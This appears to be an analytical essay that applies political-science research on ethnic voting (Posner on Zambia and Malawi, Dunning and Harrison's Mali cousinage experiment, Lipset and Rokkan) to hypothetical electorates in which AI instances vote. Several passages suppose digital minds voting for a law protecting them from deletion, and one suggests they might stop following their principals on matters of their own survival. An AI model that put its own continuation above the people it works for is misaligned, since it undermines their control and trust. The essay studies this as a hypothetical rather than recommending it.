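Humans do something like this too. McCauley (2014) randomly assigned participants in an African study to a setting that emphasised either their religion or their ethnic group. Those reminded of their ethnicity gave priority to benefits that depend on where a person lives, while those reminded of their religion cared more about moral conduct. McCauley argues that this is because ethnic groups in the area have their own territories, while world religions extend far beyond them. Similarly, a campaign that addressed instances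 as X's models might get them thinking about cheap power for X's data centres, while one that addressed them as digital minds might get them thinking about principles such as a ban on deletion.

### When politicians take up a group line

Two groups can differ in language and custom for centuries without voting against each other. To find out when such differences start to matter politically, *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, by the political scientist Daniel Posner (2004), compares the Chewas and the Tumbukas, two peoples who live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi. The British South Africa Company first drew that border for administrative purposes, without regard to who lived where, so the two peoples differ in the same ways in both countries.

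Chewas and Tumbukas in Malawi were more likely than those in Zambia to say they would not want to marry into the other group or vote for one of its members. In Zambia, the two groups were political allies.

Posner attributes the contrast to the groups' size relative to each country's population. Malawi is small and each group makes up a large share of its population, so a politician can build a national following by appealing to Chewas as Chewas or to Tumbukas as Tumbukas. In Zambia, which is larger, neither group has enough members to be a useful political base on its own, so politicians appeal to both as people from the Eastern region. On this account, a division between groups matters politically when the groups are large enough to help someone win power.

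Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, is convinced that old differences between the groups cannot explain the contrast, but sees a problem with the rest of the argument, because Zambia and Malawi differ in many ways besides size. Posner presents evidence against some alternative explanations, including electoral rules and the influence of missionaries, but a direct test would mean changing Zambia's size while holding everything else constant. The public also may not respond to a politician's appeal. Robinson (2017), in *The Political Logic of Cultural Revival*, a study of the Lhomwe people of Malawi, notes that researchers have concentrated on the leaders who try to mobilise ethnic groups and know less about when ordinary people follow them.

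If Posner is right, the number of digital voters matters a great deal. In the example, 95% of digital voters and 40% of humans support the deletion law, so it passes once digital voters exceed about 18% of the electorate. Below that level, digital voters lose even though they vote almost unanimously, and a party that hopes to govern has little reason to build itself around them.

Digital voters make up 40% of the electorate, so their support is well worth winning. A party that supports protection can win with its 380 digital votes and just 121 of the 600 human votes. A party that opposes protection gets 20 digital votes and needs 481 human votes, or 80% of them. Its leaders would probably do better to campaign on the tax, where the result would flip if 31 voters changed sides, compared with 121 for the deletion law. So even when the digital group is large and united, politicians on the losing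 side have a motive to bring up an issue that divides it.

Parties also combine issues. Lipset and Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, observe that most Western parties that hope to win a majority are made up of groups that disagree about a great deal but are more hostile to the other side. A digital voter who joined such a party over the deletion law would be allied with people who wanted particular tax policies.

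A party is easier to build around a group when its members also share an economic position. Houle, Kenny and Park (2019), in *The Structure of Ethnic Inequality and Ethnic Voting*, argue that overlapping ethnic and class divisions help politicians mobilise an ethnic group. If digital minds could vote but not own property, a property tax would cost them nothing and might pay for things they wanted. They would then share an interest in the tax as well as in the deletion law, and the 0.07 overlap would probably rise. They would be more divided if some of them were allowed to become rich.

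The weak point in the comparison with Zambia and Malawi is that nobody there could choose the size of the groups. Human populations change slowly, so Chewa politicians in Zambia could not multiply their voters tenfold before an election, but somebody with enough hardware could do that with digital minds. If each instance had one vote, a politician or developer could add instances to a group that was too small to be politically useful until it was large enough.

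### An experiment on crossing ties

Political scientists can rarely tell whether ties that cross group lines cause people to vote less by group or are merely more common where politics is calmer. Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, found a way to test this in Mali. The country had many ethnic groups but no ethnic parties, and a person's ethnicity predicted their vote poorly.

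One proposed reason was cousinage, or joking cousinship. Because of old alliances between families, Malians with certain surnames treat each other as cousins and exchange a standard set of jokes, even if they have never met. A Keita and a Coulibaly are joking cousins, although the Keita belong to the Malinké ethnic group and the Coulibaly to the Bambara. The tie can give a voter a reason to trust a politician from another ethnic group.

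Dunning and Harrison filmed two actors giving the same campaign speech. They recruited people across Bamako, the capital, showed them a speech on a portable player, and varied only what they said about the politician's surname. Depending on the random assignment, the name marked him as:

- a joking cousin from the participant's own ethnic group
- someone from the participant's group who was not a cousin
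- a cousin from another group
- someone from another group who was not a cousin

Other participants heard that he shared their surname, or heard no name. Everyone then rated the speech and the speaker, and said whether the speech made them want to vote for him. If cousinage weakens ethnic voting, participants should rate a cousin from another group higher than a stranger from another group.

Dunning explains that choosing the surnames was the hard part. The researchers needed a list of more than 200 names, with a record of which were cousins of which. They tried early versions on 169 people and then on 47 more. Participants could identify the politician's ethnic group from his surname 75% of the time, with more than 14 groups to choose from, but they made more mistakes about who was a cousin. Malians disagree about some of the ties, so for the main study the researchers used only names whose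 relationship nearly everyone would recognise.

The results supported the idea that cousinage helps explain why ethnicity had so little to do with how Malians voted. In a 2009 working paper with the same title, Dunning and Harrison add that a shared ethnic group and a cousinage tie each made a politician's promises more credible. Because the two ties cut across each other, neither became the main basis for choosing a candidate.

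This experiment is better evidence of cause than Posner's comparison, because each participant heard a surname chosen at random. But participants reacted to one filmed speech by an unknown politician, and people are likely to know much more about the candidates in a real election. The participants also all came from the capital, and too few of them were women.

Mali's later history also limits what you can conclude from the experiment. In 2012 a rebellion took over the north and soldiers overthrew the government. The Tuareg, who were at the centre of that rebellion, are joking cousins of the Songhay, but Bridges from Bamako's *What's to love about Mali* (2013) notes that this had not prevented conflict between them. One Malian called the tie "non-binding". Bridges from Bamako's *The end of the Malian exception?* (2025) describes a long history of conflict between herders and farmers from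 different ethnic groups, increasingly driven by status hierarchies within groups and by predatory courts and security forces. Cousinage may well have made people readier to vote across ethnic lines, but it could not settle disputes over land or make the courts fair. Crossing ties among digital minds might similarly affect how they vote on taxes but do little to calm a dispute over whether they may be deleted.

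Digital minds also have nothing quite like cousinage, which works because Malians grow up with it and can recognise a cousin by name. Their nearest equivalent might be a shared workplace. If an instance of X's model and an instance of Y's had run the same hospital ward for years, they might trust each other on health policy more than they trusted other instances of their own models. Researchers could test this by adapting the Malian experiment. They would show many instances the same speech and randomly vary whether the candidate was human or digital, which developer had trained it, and whether it worked for the instance's employer.

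### Three possible electorates

The same 600 humans and 400 digital voters can divide in very different ways, depending on how many developers there are, whom the digital minds work for and what the parties disagree about. The table gives the scores for three cases.

| Case | Tax: digital cohesion | Tax: overlap | Deletion law: digital cohesion | Deletion law: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant developer | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
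| Many developers, individual principals | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Many developers, live fight over rights | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

**One dominant developer.** X has trained 360 of the digital voters and Y only 40. Each lineage votes at the same rates as before, with 80% of X's instances and 20% of Y's supporting the tax, so the digital vote is now 296 to 104. Digital cohesion on the tax has risen from 0.15 to 0.48 because X's lineage now makes up most of the group, although no model has changed its views. The leanings of X's instances on any subject now largely determine how digital voters as a group differ from human voters. If training had given the instances X's point of view, the stacking would be worst on measures that affect X itself, such as a plan to break up the company.

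Loyalty to a varied set of principals would undo most of this. If 80% of digital voters followed principals who were evenly divided over the tax, and the rest voted with their lineage, the digital vote would split about 219 to 181 and cohesion would fall to 0.10. X could also train its model to abstain, but that would let Y decide the outcome. The humans are tied, so Y's 40 instances, voting 32 to 8 against, would defeat the tax by 332 to 308.

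**Many developers with individual principals.** Ten developers each have 40 instances on the register, and their models' leanings on the tax cancel out. Each digital mind works for a different person, and 80% of the minds vote as their principals wish. These principals hold the same range of opinions as humans in general. The digital minds then split 200 to 200 on the tax.

The deletion law is more surprising. Only 40% of the principals support it, compared with 95% of the minds that vote for themselves. Digital minds therefore favour it by just 204 to 196, too few to outweigh the human majority against it, and the law fails by 556 to 444. If every digital mind had voted for itself, the law would have passed by 620 to 380, so digital minds would have lost their own protection through loyalty to the people they work for.

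In this case, the principals' wealth stacks. If people who oppose the tax have three-quarters of the digital minds, the digital vote on it becomes 120 to 280, with a cohesion of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.20. This result would reflect who could afford the most digital minds, though a journalist might report it as digital minds opposing the tax.

The pattern would reverse if digital minds stopped following their principals on matters of survival, where disobedience seems most likely. If only 20% followed their principals on the deletion law, the digital vote would be 336 to 64, the law would pass, and cohesion would be 0.68. They could still vote as their principals wished on taxes, so someone who studied only ordinary measures would have no warning.

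**Many developers and a party dispute over rights.** In the last case, digital voters from many developers start with the totals in the original example, 230 to 170 on the tax and 380 to 20 on the deletion law. This time, one party supports both the tax and the deletion law, and the other opposes both.

A fight over rights can turn a division that used to cross the human–digital line into one that stacks with it, because people often adopt their party's position on things they care less about. If half of the 170 digital voters who opposed the tax now accept it because the party that protects them supports it, the digital vote on the tax becomes 315 to 85. Humans may do the same. If their views on the two measures were initially unrelated, and half of those who disagreed with their new party about the tax adopted its position, the human vote would move from 300–300 to 270–330. Together, these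 shifts would raise the overlap on the tax from 0.07 to 0.34, although the tax has nothing to do with digital minds.

An early settlement would be the surest way to prevent that. If both parties accepted protection from deletion, digital voters could choose between them on other grounds, as Lipset's account of southern Germany would suggest. The 240 humans and 380 digital voters behind the law also divide about 55 to 45 over the tax before any of them adopt a party line, so a rival party could split them by making the tax the main issue. The division between humans and digital voters would also matter less if the argument moved from deletion to something scarce, such as which models get to use the newest machines.

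### Retraining between elections

Human divisions usually last because each generation inherits the parties and loyalties of the one before. Lipset compared this to dice that become more heavily loaded towards a number each time it comes up, an image he borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber. In the same way, a past conflict makes the next one more likely to follow the same lines.

Digital voters could inherit much less. In the original electorate, Y might retrain its model so that its instances voted 120 to 30 for the tax, the same rate as X's. The digital vote would go from 230–170 to 320–80, raising cohesion from 0.15 to 0.6 and the overlap from 0.07 to 0.30. If X retrained its model instead, and its instances voted 200 to 50 against, the digital vote would be 80 to 320. Cohesion would again be 0.6, but the tax would fail by 620 to 380. A forecaster could correctly predict that digital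 voters would become more united and still be wrong about whether the tax would pass.

Instances that kept their memories might not all shift as far, since much of an instance's behavior comes from the text it carries. Developers would release updates at different times, so their lineages would not usually shift at the same time. But a new law or government purchasing rule could cause them to, by giving every developer the same reason to retrain at once.

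A party that depended on X's instances could lose 150 of the 1,000 votes overnight, so its leaders would have good reason to court X's executives as well as the instances. Human voters who lost a close vote on the tax because of a software update might start to question whether digital minds should vote at all, and the tax dispute could turn into the kind of fight over rights that makes other divisions stack.

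It would be rash to call a digital bloc a cleavage after one or even two elections, because the model behind it might be gone by the next vote.

### Common errors of judgement

Questionnaires are the most plentiful evidence about models' politics, but they may not show whether digital minds would vote as a bloc. In the Swiss tests, a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted in referendums. A questionnaire also records what a model favours when it is answering for nobody in particular. Among the digital minds with individual principals, it would show 95% support for the deletion law, which got only 51% of their votes. The choice of questions also affects the result. The voters in the original example would look divided on twenty questions about taxes and schools, but might look like a single bloc on twenty about deletion and retraining.

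Another mistake is to treat humans as a fixed opposing side. In the original example, 360 humans voted against the deletion law. If their views on the tax were typical, 180 of them supported it, along with 230 digital voters. Those 180 people opposed most digital voters on the deletion law and lost, but sided with most of them on the tax and won. The digital voters also needed human allies, because the deletion law would have failed by 620 to 380 if every human had opposed it. Anyone who predicts a contest between humans and machines has to explain what would unite the humans.

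Each model's share of the electorate is the easiest thing to overlook, because researchers usually give every model they test the same weight. Suppose instances of nine models vote 90% in favour of a measure, and instances of a tenth vote 90% against. Average support across the ten models is 82%. But if the tenth model accounts for 70% of the instances on the electoral register, only 34% of digital voters support the measure. To forecast the vote, you would need to know how many registered instances each model has. Sales figures and user numbers are poor substitutes, because a developer can run a million instances for a single customer.
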